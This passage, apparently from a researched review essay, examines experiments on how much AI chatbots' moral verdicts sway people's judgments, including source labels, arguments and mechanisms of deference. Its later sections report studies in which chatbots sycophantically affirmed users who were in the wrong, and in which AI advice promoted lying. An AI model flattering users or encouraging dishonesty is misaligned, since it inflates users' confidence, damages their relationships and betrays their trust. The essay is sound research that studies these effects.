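| Tamura and colleagues | Bridge | Yes | 37% reversed their judgment |
| Wolff | Bridge | Yes | 11% reversed their choice |
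| Landes and colleagues, first study | Six everyday dilemmas | No | Gap of about 13 points on a 100-point scale |
| Landes and colleagues, second study | Two everyday dilemmas | Yes | Gap of about 24 points on a 100-point scale |
| Wolff | Two everyday dilemmas | Yes | 17% reversed their choice |

Results conflict on whether judging first removes most of the influence. Krügel and colleagues' gap and Wolff's 11% suggest that it does, while Ikeda's and Tamura and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. The studies also differ in country, wording and the length of the advice. Tamura and colleagues' participants read a long counterargument aloud to an experimenter, whereas Wolff's read two sentences on a screen. Such differences could easily outweigh any effect of a first judgment.

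The difference between 0.24 and the bridge results may not be due to first judgments. When Landes and colleagues tested six everyday dilemmas without asking for a first judgment, the gap was only about 13 points. Advice may move people less when the question is whether to keep a promise than when it is whether to kill someone.

The second study's larger gap doesn't mean that judging first made people easier to persuade, either, because Landes and colleagues chose its two dilemmas for how well advice had worked on them in the first study. A fairer comparison uses the same two dilemmas in both studies, but for the first study they report only test statistics, not the gaps. If each group had about 47 people, and their answers varied about as much as in the third study, the first study's gaps would be roughly 30 points for the laptop and 20 for the car. The average of 25 is almost the same as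 the 24 points among people who judged first.

This is the closest available comparison, since the advice, the scale and the country were the same, and it shows no sign that forming a judgment first protected people. But the comparison is rough, because the samples were small enough to miss a difference of about 10 points and participants in the second study had also spent time with AdviceAI.

To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to write down their judgment of a moral dilemma before seeing a chatbot's verdict and others to see the verdict immediately. There is no known experiment of this kind on moral verdicts. Ideally, a third group would think about the dilemma first without recording an answer. If that group resisted the verdict as much as the people who wrote down a judgment, the resistance would come from having an opinion. If only the people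 who wrote one down resisted, the cause would more likely be commitment to the recorded answer.

### Asking users to commit to a view first

Researchers have studied whether it matters if people answer before or after seeing an AI's recommendation in other decisions, such as predictions of risk. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites two studies in which people relied less on an AI system's mistaken recommendations if they had first made a provisional decision. It also describes an experiment that found no significant difference in accuracy between the two orders, although participants who answered first were 65% more likely to revise their answers. People who see a recommendation first can build it into their first answer, which leaves them less to revise, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that the AI had more influence on those who answered first.

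The other evidence is similarly mixed. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of the order of human and AI judgments in clinical imaging, cites earlier work by Green and Chen in which requiring a provisional prediction improved performance only marginally, and another study that detected no difference between the orders. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an experiment in which some participants predicted a risk before seeing the AI's recommendation and others saw it immediately. Deciding first can improve how much people rely on the AI overall, but it doesn't necessarily help them tell when the AI is likely to be better than they are.

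That limitation matters for moral advice. If committing to a judgment first makes users give every verdict less weight, they will follow fewer bad verdicts but also ignore more good ones. Researchers can check which effect is larger in a prediction task, but for a moral question they would first need a standard for when the chatbot's verdict is better than the user's. A user who writes down a hasty or selfish view may also become more attached to it.

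It may also matter whether a user tells the chatbot her view or writes it down privately. If she tells the chatbot, it may just agree with her, so writing the view down privately seems wiser. Maier and colleagues' conversations offer only weak evidence on this. On average, people who named an amount at the start of the chat changed their planned donation about as much as those who didn't. Naming an amount was associated with more change for one type of advisor, chatbot or human, and less for the other. But the study didn't assign people to reveal their intentions, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

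A better-supported reason to write down a first view is to have a record of it. Wolfe and Williams found that readers of an opposing text remembered only about a quarter of the change in their opinion. A dated note would let a user see how far her view has moved, even if writing it didn't help her resist the chatbot's advice.

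## Does knowing that the advisor is a machine change its weight?

People who open ChatGPT know that a machine will answer. If people give little weight to a machine's moral advice, that knowledge should protect them from being swayed, which would make the shifts in the trolley experiments harder to explain. Users may also have seen this particular machine give bad advice, or have learned something disreputable about where its advice comes from, such as the data its makers trained it on. Researchers have tested all three kinds of knowledge, and they usually have a clearer effect on what people say about an advisor than on how far its advice moves them.

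### What people say about artificial advisors

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants in all. In each of the first two, about 1,000 people in the UK judged dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers won't find the people hiding with it. They then read a recommendation from either a human expert or an artificial moral advisor, with the same justification in both cases. Participants rated the artificial advisor less trustworthy and were less willing to trust it on other issues. They also said they would blame someone more for following its advice.

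This distrust remained after Myers and Everett took participants' own judgments into account, so disagreement with the advice doesn't fully explain it. People who agreed with a human advisor tended to expect to agree again on a different problem, but those who agreed with the AI were less inclined to expect this.

The label also changed what people expected to hear. In the second study, participants were more surprised when the AI appealed to a duty than when it appealed to the greater good, and the reverse was true for the human. When Myers and Everett controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice, recommending a killing for the greater good reduced trust in the human advisor more than trust in the AI. People may therefore trust a machine less at first but lose less trust in it when it gives an unpopular verdict.

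None of this measures the weight of advice, because participants gave their own judgment only before reading the recommendation. A person can doubt an advisor in general and still think it is right about the baby.

In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), by Claessens and colleagues, 6,896 participants from 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisors more than AI, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. They nevertheless tended to adjust their moral judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. Their lower trust in AI didn't cancel its influence, but it could have reduced it. To find out, we need to compare this shift with how far people move towards the same advice from a human.

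Whether people say they prefer human or AI advice also depends on whether they have seen the advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), 642 people considered dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's New York Times column. One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI in 27.4% of cases. A second group read Appiah's answer and one by GPT-4, with the sources named, and preferred the AI's answer 46.8% of the time. A third group read the same answers without the sources named and preferred the AI's 53.7% of the time.

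Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that part of the rise from 27.4% to 46.8% may come from a change in the question rather than from experience reducing aversion. The first group said whom they would rather ask, and the second said which answer was more useful. In four of the twenty dilemmas, including one about moving unattended beach gear, the AI did worse once people had read the answers. In these cases Appiah had given clear directions and GPT-4 had been more abstract.

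The second and third groups answered the same question about the same texts, so the 7-point difference between them is a fair estimate of the effect of disclosure. It isn't purely a penalty for being a machine, because the labels also revealed that the other answer came from a human expert. Some people may have thought more of Appiah's answer without thinking less of GPT-4's.

### The same advice under two names

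Researchers test how a label affects people's own judgments by giving everyone the same advice and varying only the name attached to it. In the first of three studies, Landes and colleagues showed 189 people in the UK six everyday dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. Some participants read that the advice came from "ChatGPT-4o, the flagship LLM", and others read that it came from Frederick Shields, who "holds a PhD in philosophy".

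In a study by Landes and colleagues, participants rated the philosopher's reliability at 57.6 out of 100 on average and the chatbot's at 51.1. They also trusted the philosopher more when the advice was altruistic, but trusted both advisors about equally little when it was selfish. The content of the advice mattered far more than the advisor's name, with reliability ratings averaging 73.0 for altruistic advice and 34.7 for selfish advice. Participants' own judgments shifted with the advice, and the shift did not differ significantly between the two names.

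An experiment from March 2021, before ChatGPT existed, had a similar result. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2021), in *Zombies in the Loop?*, asked 633 Americans to imagine choosing between a friend and a stranger. In one story, a recruiter thinks the stranger is better qualified for a job but feels obliged to her friend. In the others, a prosecutor decides whose firm to raid, and an official decides who gets a place on a kidney transplant list. Either an impartial human advisor or an algorithm imitating such advisors' judgments told participants that favouring the friend was or wasn't acceptable.

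When the human advisor approved of favouring the friend, 43% of participants leaned that way, compared with 23% when the advisor disapproved. For the algorithm, the figures were 34% and 20%. The difference was 20 percentage points for the human and 14 for the algorithm, but chance could easily account for that gap.

Wolff compared the two advisors more directly by letting them contradict each other. In his third study, 361 people considered two high-conflict sacrificial dilemmas and two everyday ones. Each dilemma came with a few sentences of advice from an AI and a few from a person, shown beside a photograph presented as that person's. When the advisors agreed, participants tended to follow them. The odds of choosing the utilitarian option in a sacrificial dilemma were about eight times as high when both advisors recommended it as when both opposed it, although the estimate is uncertain,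 with a range from about two to 34 times.

When the human and AI advisors disagreed, participants followed each about half the time. This is some of the best evidence against a strong preference for human advice, because an aversion to machines should be easiest to see when a human alternative is on the same screen. People who found the AI's advice more helpful were more likely to follow it, and those who felt more similar to the human advisor were more likely to follow the human. But helpfulness may not explain their choices, since people may well call advice helpful because it supports what they have already decided.

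Wolff concludes that his four studies showed no meaningful differences between human and AI advisors, but the second study contains an exception. In everyday dilemmas about people who weren't close to the participant, altruistic advice was more effective when it was labeled as coming from a human. Wolff suggests that a person's advice signals what others expect in a way that a machine's doesn't.

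### How large a difference could the experiments have missed?

A non-significant result is compatible with the label making no difference, but it may be equally compatible with a large difference. In Landes and colleagues' first study, opposite advice produced a gap of about 13 points under one label, and the gap under the other differed by about 2 points. The published test statistic implies a 95% interval for that difference of 13 points in one direction to 9 in the other, so one advisor could have been twice as influential as the other without the study detecting it.

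The bridge experiments by Krügel and colleagues are more informative because the advice had large effects. Myers and Everett say the first experiment found the same influence under both labels, but the percentages suggest that the influence differed. The calculations below are not the researchers' own.

In the first experiment, opposite advice opened a gap of 38 points under ChatGPT's name, 17 points less than under the "moral advisor" label. To see how uncertain this is, note that a share p in a group of n people has a variance of p(1 − p) ÷ n, and that the variances of separate groups add up. If the 767 participants were spread evenly across the conditions, each of the four groups had about 96 people, and the standard error of the difference is

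√[(0.63 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.72 × 0.28 + 0.17 × 0.83) ÷ 96] ≈ 0.089

The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 34 points in the human's favour to almost exactly zero. The result isn't quite significant by the usual convention, but it would be odd to call it evidence of equality.

The table shows the other experiments, analyzed with the same method. In the first four rows, influence is the percentage-point gap between people who received opposite advice. In the last row, from Wolff's fourth study, it is the percentage of choices that people reversed after being advised against them. A negative difference means the machine had less influence.

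| Experiment | Human advisor | Machine's influence | Human's influence | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend or stranger, 2021 | Impartial advisor | 14 | 20 | −6 (−20 to 8) |
| Bridge, 2022, with argument | "Moral advisor" | 38 | 55 | −17 (−34 to 0) |
| Bridge, 2023, with argument | "Moral advisor" | 43 | 57 | −14 (−27 to −1) |
| Bridge, 2023, without argument | "Moral advisor" | 54 | 59 | −5 (−18 to 8) |
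| Reversed choices | Earlier participant | 13 | 17 | −4 (−9 to 2) |

In every row of the table, the machine had between 69% and 92% as much influence as the human. On average, ChatGPT's gap was about 15 points smaller than the human's in the two bridge comparisons with an argument, with more weight given to the more precise one and an interval from 4 to 26. Those are the two largest differences in the table, so it is fairer to include the bridge comparison without an argument too. The average difference then falls to 11 points, and its interval, from 3 to 19, still excludes zero.

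There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. Three of the rows come from the same team and dilemma, and the figures leave out the switch dilemma from 2022. The calculations assume groups of equal size and start from rounded percentages, which matters when an interval ends so close to zero. The label may also have affected who passed Krügel and colleagues' checks. In Wolff's study, each person made several choices, so the true interval is probably somewhat wider.

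The human label may also have added weight to the advice, because "moral advisor" sounds like a profession. People might have given less weight to the same text from a stranger. In Wolff's fourth study, where the human was only an earlier participant, the difference was small. However, a doctorate in philosophy gave Frederick Shields no detectable advantage in persuasion.

A modest reduction therefore seems more likely than no difference. Suppose a person's advice would have moved the woman with the laptop 30 of the 60 points between her view and the advisor's. If the machine label cut that influence by a quarter, a chatbot's advice would still move her 22 or 23 points. The label would add to the discount that people apply to any advisor, but most of the influence would remain.

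Showing that the labels are practically equal would take much larger experiments. Researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, say 5 points, and then show that the whole interval lies within that range. With percentages like those in the bridge experiments, they would need at least 1,150 people in each of the four groups, or about 4,600 in all, even if the observed difference were exactly zero. The bridge half of the 2022 experiment had about 384 people.

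### A bad record and a tainted source

Krügel and colleagues' 2021 paper summarises opposing findings from older research on factual advice. Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people lose confidence in an algorithm too easily after seeing it make mistakes, and then prefer to rely on a human, even one who performs worse. This is known as algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg and colleagues reported that people gave an algorithm's estimate more weight than another person's, in tasks ranging from guessing weights to predicting romantic matches. They called this algorithm appreciation.

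The findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues pointed out that Dietvorst's participants had also followed the algorithm more than the human until they saw it make mistakes. Aversion would then be a reaction to those mistakes and not to machines as such. People may also dislike the idea of consulting a machine but still use its advice once they have it, much as Meincke and colleagues' participants seldom chose the AI before they had read what it wrote.

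Moral advice fits neither pattern neatly. If algorithm appreciation carried over, the machine should have had more influence, but the table shows it had less. Algorithm aversion depends on people seeing the machine make an error, which they rarely can on moral questions. The woman with the laptop, for example, won't learn from any later event whether she was right to break her promise.

In the second study by Landes and colleagues, the chatbot that recommended interpretive dance made obvious errors. Its later advice on the dilemma still opened a gap 5 points larger than the useful version's (95% interval from 5 points smaller to 15 points larger), so the bad record probably removed no more than about a fifth of the influence. The comparison of names in the first study could not rule out a large loss.

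Participants did notice how bad the useless version was. After seeing two of its answers, they rated its quality at −33 on average, on a scale from −50 to 50. After they read its sensible advice about the dilemma, the average rose to about 1, still well below the 31 for the useful version. They seem to have judged the new advice largely afresh. The experiment didn't test earlier mistakes that were about moral questions or that harmed the user.

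In their other two experiments from 2021, Krügel and colleagues gave participants reasons to distrust the algorithm. In one, participants learned that nobody knew what the algorithm's advice was based on, and they followed it anyway. In the other, the algorithm imitated the judgments of convicted criminals, while a separate group received advice directly from a convict. The algorithm's advice still influenced people's decisions, but the convict's had no detectable effect.

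The contrast is striking because the advice had an equally bad origin in both cases. People may think of a convict as someone with his own motives and of an algorithm as a neutral summary, even when it summarises convicts. They may also no longer have had the algorithm's origin in mind when they decided. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. It also isn't enough to find a significant effect for one advisor and not the other, since the two effects could still be nearly the same size. Only a direct comparison can show that the bad origin reduced the algorithm's influence less than the convict's.

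Krügel and colleagues conclude that people trust AI too much, but they also grant that criminals often know what is right and do the wrong thing anyway. A participant who reasoned this way would have had no strong grounds for dismissing the algorithm, though she should then have listened to the convict as well. The algorithm was also imaginary and gave only a verdict. Users can also judge a chatbot by its fluent answer, so the origin of its training data could matter even less to them.

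### What disclosure can do

Experiments outside morality also find that a machine label lowers people's opinion of advice. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants read advice by ChatGPT and were told that either ChatGPT or another online worker had written it. Those told it came from ChatGPT rated the advice as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic, and were less inclined to recommend following it. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice more credible when it came from a licensed nurse than from an AI, but the source mattered less than whether the advice seemed intuitive. The title of *People devalue generative AI’s competence but not its advice* describes a similar finding for personal and societal problems.

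Requiring chatbots to identify themselves is therefore unlikely to remove much of their influence on moral judgments, because most users already know they are talking to a chatbot. Disclosure matters more when someone would otherwise assume that a person wrote the advice, for example when a friend pastes in a chatbot's answer as his own or a columnist uses one without saying so. Some readers may then look for another advisor, and the rest may give the advice somewhat less weight.

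Whether it is better to give a machine's advice less weight depends on how good the advice is. Under the weighting formula for factual estimates, a label should lower the weight of advice only if it indicates that the advisor is less accurate. "Written by AI" is a crude indicator because it applies equally to careful and careless answers. In a pilot study by Meincke and colleagues, 187 respondents, including 17 ethics scholars and clergy, found GPT-4's advice about as useful as Appiah's when they didn't know the source. Useful advice isn't necessarily right, but if the two were equally good, giving the machine's advice less weight would only add to people's tendency to underuse advice.

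A more informative label would describe how the chatbot performs on the kind of question being asked, such as how often it reverses its verdict when users reword the case. A user could check that by asking again in a new conversation. She might not act on a general warning, since participants in the experiments with useless and tainted advisors were influenced even though they had good reasons for distrust. Seeing two contradictory answers to her own question might affect her more, because she couldn't follow both.

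Meincke and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that organisations could let people consider the arguments before revealing who wrote them. This would keep people from dismissing the arguments in advance out of prejudice against machines, but Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that it raises questions about manipulation. Telling people afterwards may also be too late, because they would then have to undo an influence they can't easily measure.

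## Why do people follow the verdict?

Advice keeps most of its influence even when people are told that it comes from a machine or shown that the machine has a bad record, so something else must explain why they move towards its verdict. The woman with the laptop might find the chatbot's argument convincing. She might adopt the verdict because the chatbot gave it and nothing about it looks wrong. She might be glad to escape a hard choice, or want permission to take the stranger's $350. Or she might already have held the same view, and the chatbot only made her surer of it.

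Several of these can be true of the same person, but they lead us to expect different results:

| Explanation | Do good reasons add influence? | Does trust in the advisor matter? | Does difficulty matter? | Does it matter what the user already thinks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion by argument | Yes | Little | Only if she lacks reasons of her own | No, a good argument can overturn her view |
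| Deference | No, but bad reasons remove it | Yes, unless she only checks the answer | Yes, if hard answers are harder to check | Somewhat, since a verdict far from her view looks less sound |
| Relief | No | Little | Yes, hard choices should show much more influence | No, either verdict ends the dilemma |
| Permission | Only as an excuse | Only if the advisor can share the blame | Yes, when duty and desire conflict | Yes, she follows the verdict she wants |
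| Agreement | No | Trust is a result, not a cause | No clear prediction | Yes, she grows surer of the view she had |

### Do arguments do the persuading?

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know their own reasons but not the advisor's. A chatbot can give as many reasons for its verdict as the user wants. If Yaniv is right, a verdict with reasons should change people's judgments more than a verdict alone.

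In the bridge experiment of May 2023, Krügel and colleagues found no sign that adding an argument made a verdict more influential. Groups given opposite verdicts from ChatGPT differed in their own judgments by 43 percentage points when the verdict came with an argument and by 54 when it didn't. Under the "moral advisor" label, the gaps were 57 and 59. If the groups were of equal size, adding an argument changed the gap by an average of −6 points, with a 95% interval from −15 to 3, though this is a calculation from the published percentages and not the researchers' own. Even at the top of that interval, the argument added only about 3 points to a gap of more than 50. The interval is therefore much stronger evidence against the argument adding much than a non-significant result alone would be.

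The bridge dilemma may be an unusually bad test of the effect of arguments, though. ChatGPT was answering whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five, and that question already contains the main reason for saying yes, so anyone who reads a bare "yes" can supply the argument herself. But if the woman with the laptop hasn't considered that her uncle could easily find another one, an argument that points this out might well move her further than a bare verdict would.

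An argument also gives the reader something to object to. Wolff suggests this is why utilitarian advice had so little effect in his first experiment. Each piece of advice came with a short explanation, which may have drawn attention to how unpleasant it is to use one person to save others. Wolff didn't test advice without an explanation, so this remains a guess. ChatGPT's influence dropped by 11 points when it gave an argument, which fits Wolff's suggestion but could be due to chance.

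Krügel and colleagues also asked participants how plausible the advice was. Among those who followed it, people who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it more plausible than people who thought the same text came from a moral advisor. This comparison leaves out everyone who rejected the advice, so it can't show that ChatGPT persuades by seeming plausible and human advisors by some other means. If people are a little more reluctant to follow a machine's advice, those who do will tend to be the ones who found it convincing, and their average rating will be higher even if the stated source changes nobody's opinion of the text. People may also call advice plausible because they have just acted on it.

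### Is it enough that the answer seems good enough?

In their third study, Landes and colleagues had 663 participants in the UK judge an everyday dilemma on the slider from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic), then try out the useful version of AdviceAI. When the dilemma came up again, AdviceAI recommended the selfish option to everyone, giving good reasons, bad reasons or no reasons.

Some participants saw sensible reasons, such as the claim that the uncle would understand a smart financial move. Others saw only a recommendation and a neutral restatement of the case, which kept the length about the same. The rest saw obviously absurd reasons. AdviceAI told them that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200, and it cited the predictions of fortune-telling squirrels.

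| Reasons | Participants | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 220 | About 10 points towards the selfish option |
| None | 223 | 7 points towards the selfish option |
| Absurd | 220 | 7 points towards the altruistic option |

Landes and colleagues report the shifts for the last two groups and the average for the first two combined, and the first figure is calculated from these. They found no significant difference between giving sensible reasons and giving none, and conclude that people defer to the recommendation itself. But the 3-point difference has a 95% interval from about 1 point in favour of the bare recommendation to 7 points in favour of the reasons, so sensible reasons could have doubled the effect. The bare recommendation also named the obvious reason for the choice, describing it as the one "where you sell the laptop for more money". The bridge experiment is better evidence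 that arguments add little.

The absurd reasons clearly mattered, since the result with them differed by 14 points from the result with the bare recommendation. Why people moved against the advice is less clear. Someone who decides that an advisor is talking nonsense should ignore the advice and keep her original judgment. Perhaps participants felt that if squirrels were the best case for breaking the promise, the case must be weak. Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted the reversal and advise caution about it. They also had no group that judged the dilemma twice without advice, so part of the 7-point move could have come from judging it a second time.

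Their explanation is that users glance at the answer and accept it if it "seems good enough", meaning that nothing is plainly wrong with it. This would fit the second study, in which the chatbot that recommended interpretive dance was about as influential as the useful one. Its earlier answers were ridiculous, but the answer participants were then shown was sensible. On this account, people defer to the answer more than to the advisor, which would explain why their ratings of the advisor are a poor guide to its influence.

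Participants mostly rejected the idea that a recommendation from AdviceAI was in itself a reason to change their answer. That doesn't rule out deference, since people are often wrong about what influenced them. But equal influence with and without reasons doesn't prove deference either, because someone who reads a verdict may look at the case again and find her own reasons for the recommended option. Neither experiment had a group that read the reasons without a verdict, which would have helped to distinguish these two explanations.

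People can defer to someone else's opinion and still discount it egocentrically, because they may defer less than they should. Yaniv's students saw a stranger's estimate of a date without any reasons for it, so they could give it weight only because someone else held that opinion. The weight they gave it, 0.27, was a measure of deference and also the standard example of egocentric discounting.

By that measure, participants deferred very little to AdviceAI. They started at about 25 on the slider, 75 points from the selfish end. A shift of 7 points is 9% of that distance, and a shift of 10 points is 13%. Both are well below Yaniv's 27%, although the true weights would be higher if participants took the recommendation to be less extreme than the end of the slider. A few people may also have deferred completely. If 9 in every 100 participants had moved all the way to the selfish end and the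 rest had ignored the advice, the average shift would still be about 7 points.

### Is advice a way out of a hard choice?

In *Justification optional*, the published version of the 2023 bridge experiment, Krügel and colleagues suggest that people follow advice because it offers an easy escape from a dilemma. On their account, someone who has to choose between killing one stranger and letting five die wants the choice to be over and will accept any verdict. They reach this view by ruling out two other explanations. Adding arguments to the advice made no difference, so users weren't being persuaded by the reasoning. A moral advisor's bare verdict also worked as well as an argued one, so the explanation couldn't be peculiar to chatbots.

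Arguing by elimination only works if the list of alternatives is complete, and deference to a good-enough answer could also explain the results. Krügel and colleagues didn't measure relief, and because they used a single dilemma, they couldn't see whether advice had more influence on harder choices.

Wolff's first study varied the difficulty of the dilemmas. The 1,168 participants, mostly students in Germany, were to judge nine of them. Three were easy and had no moral content, such as whether to take a train or a bus. Three were moral but impersonal, such as one about a donation, and three were high-conflict, such as deciding whom to sacrifice in a lifeboat. Wolff dropped one of the easy dilemmas because almost everyone chose the same option. Participants received advice from an AI, a human expert or no one.

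Participants advised by the AI made the recommended choice 55% of the time in easy, impersonal and high-conflict cases alike. If people follow advice to escape hard choices, they should have followed it most in high-conflict cases such as the lifeboat and hardly at all in easy ones such as the bus stop. Wolff chose at random which option to recommend, so people who ignored the advice would have matched it about half the time. Switching the recommendation from one option to the other therefore changed the share of people choosing an option by only about 10 percentage points (2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10), far less than in the bridge experiments.

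This is the best available test of the relief explanation, and its result counts against the explanation. The result is also a little surprising, because a 2007 study by Gino and Moore, cited by Wolff, found that people relied more on factual advice as tasks became harder. Strong feelings about killing may have made people both keener to have the choice taken away and more resistant to being told what to do, so that the two effects cancelled out. But an exact match at 55% would then be a coincidence.

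Participants also rated how easy each decision was, how certain they were and how responsible they felt. None of these ratings measures relief directly, but relief should affect them. Advice made no detectable difference to certainty. It lowered the sense of responsibility only in the easy cases, where people would have the least need to shed it. According to the results section, advice made high-conflict decisions feel less easy, but according to the discussion it made them feel easier. Other negative coefficients are also read as increases in the discussion, so the ratings may have been coded backwards. But the effect on ease was barely significant (p = 0.046), so it is weak evidence either way.

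Participants who scored higher on a wisdom questionnaire, which covers traits such as self-reflection and openness to other views, followed advice slightly more often. This counts slightly against the idea that people follow advice to save effort, but the questionnaire relies on self-report, and the whole statistical model explained about 0.1% of the variation in who followed advice.

Still, the experiment may have missed the people to whom relief matters. Wolff sorted dilemmas by type, not by how torn each participant felt, and someone can be certain about the lifeboat dilemma but undecided about the bus one. The participants also hadn't asked for advice. People who turn to a chatbot because they can't bear to decide are the most likely to accept whatever answer it gives, and they have no initial opinion to defend. To test this, researchers would have to ask people how torn they are before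 showing them a verdict.

### Does the verdict give permission?

Sometimes a user knows what she wants to do and wants to be told that it's all right. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) describes an experiment, published in 2024 by Leib and other colleagues, in which participants could earn more by lying. Those who read AI advice that promoted dishonesty lied more. Participants followed AI and human advice to a similar extent, and felt as strongly that they shared responsibility with an AI advisor as with a human one.

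The excuse may even work on other people. In the 2025 experiment, evaluators could punish real decision-makers at a cost to themselves. They punished selfish behaviour less when it followed selfish advice, and more when it followed advice to be generous, than when the person had received no advice. Leib and colleagues found that evaluators held selfish people more responsible if the advice came from an AI rather than a human, but didn't punish them any differently. So people who follow selfish advice from a chatbot may also be treated more leniently.

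This explanation applies only when people are tempted, and most of the moral-judgment experiments offer no temptation. Participants gain nothing by saying that it is right to push a stranger off a bridge. When experimenters did pit self-interest against the interests of others, welcome advice was not consistently more influential than unwelcome advice. In Landes and colleagues' second study, selfish advice moved people further than altruistic advice, but only because they started further from it. In Wolff's fourth study, more people abandoned a selfish choice after altruistic advice than abandoned an altruistic choice after selfish advice. These were imaginary cases, though, and only a person with real money at stake needs an excuse. The woman with the laptop stood to gain $150, so her situation is closer to that of Leib's participants than to that of Wolff's.

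Seeking permission also makes the usual measure of discounting misleading. Someone looking for an excuse will give too much weight to the advice she wanted and too little to the advice she didn't. If experimenters assign advice at random, the average weight might be an ordinary 0.3, which would hide both errors.

### What happens when the chatbot agrees?

Chatbots often tell people that they were right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models affirmed their actions 51% of the time on average. The models were from the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones may do better. Anthropic's grader found sycophancy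 in only 9% of Claude's guidance conversations in 2026, though this was a different test.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans in all. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in one of four conflicts taken from the forum, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot the researchers had set up to affirm them or not. The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were after affirmation than after criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

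| Experiment | Participants | "I was in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, labelled as from an AI or a human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the label detectably changed these effects. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation.

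The experiments compare two opposite verdicts, much like those on the bridge dilemma. If the verdicts stood for the two ends of the scale, 6 points apart, the gaps imply weights of 0.34, 0.26 and 0.17. The weight is smallest for people's own conflicts, as we would expect from discounting, because people presumably had the firmest opinions there and knew things that the chatbot didn't. However, the live experiment also differed from the others in several ways.

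We can't tell how much of the gaps came from affirmation, because Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition. They left one out because participants often took replies meant to be neutral as implicit approval. Criticism may have lowered people's belief that they were right by more than affirmation raised it. The criticism may also have persuaded people partly through its reasons, since critical replies were much more likely than affirming ones to mention the other person's point of view. Reminding someone of how her friend saw the quarrel gives her an argument she may have overlooked, which could influence her more than one more argument about the trolley problem would.

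#### More confidence without a change of mind

When a chatbot's advice agrees with the user, measuring how far her rating moves misses most of the advice's effect. Suppose she rates an action at 70 and the chatbot's answer amounts to 75. She has little reason to defend her first view against an answer so close to it, but even if she accepts the answer completely, her rating moves only 5 points. A researcher looking only at her ratings would conclude that the advice hardly mattered.

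The effect may appear in her confidence instead. In *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, Soll, Palley and Rader (2022) asked people for their best guess and how likely they thought each possible answer was. When a good advisor largely agreed with them, their best guess barely changed, so it became hardly more accurate, but their confidence rose significantly. Since people are usually overconfident already, this can leave them worse off. Soll and colleagues conclude that people take more advice than studies of best guesses suggest.

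Some of that extra confidence is reasonable. Take two equally good judges whose errors have a variance of σ² and a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always make the same error. The variance of their average is

(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) ÷ 4 = σ²(1 + ρ) ÷ 2

If the user's and chatbot's errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), agreement halves the variance and shrinks the typical error by about 29%. The typical error shrinks by 13% if ρ is 0.5, and not at all if ρ is 1. A chatbot that adopts the user's view repeats any mistake she has made, so its agreement gives her no reason to be more confident.

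The Reddit posts give a rough idea of how weak such approval is as evidence. If we take the forum's verdict as the standard and assume that a chatbot affirms everyone who was in the right and 51% of those who were in the wrong, its approval should multiply a user's odds of having been right by 1 ÷ 0.51, or about 2. A user who thought the chances were even should now put them at about 66%. Approval from a friend who affirms 90% of those in the right and 10% of those in the wrong would justify raising them to 90%. A user who trusts the chatbot as much as such a friend will be far too confident that she was right.

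Some users seem to make that mistake. Participants often called the affirming chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that varied the source, affirmation had more effect on people who thought the advisor was objective, though the experiment did not manipulate that belief. Cheng and colleagues also found that affirmation increased trust by 6–9% in the experiment that varied the tone and in the live conversations, and that it made people more willing to use the chatbot again. This makes trust ratings in other studies hard to interpret. When people follow advice and say they trust the advisor, they may trust it because it said what they wanted to hear.

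### Which explanation fits which case?

Agreement can't explain the gap in the bridge experiments, because the researchers assigned the verdicts at random, so both groups should have held similar views beforehand. Participants are unlikely to have used the verdict as permission when they had nothing to gain, and the gap appeared even without supporting arguments. The best remaining explanation is that people partly deferred to an answer that looked sound. They could do this while still giving the chatbot's advice less weight than their own opinion. But partial deference alone doesn't explain why the bridge gaps were so much larger than the shifts on everyday dilemmas. Some of the participants may have had no opinion about the bridge or wanted to be done with the question, which might account for the difference.

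Outside experiments, agreement between the user and the chatbot probably matters much more. Users choose what to ask and how to tell the story, and a chatbot that tends to approve of what users say will often give the verdict they already held. Users who follow that verdict can appear to defer to the chatbot while giving almost no weight to any opinion but their own.

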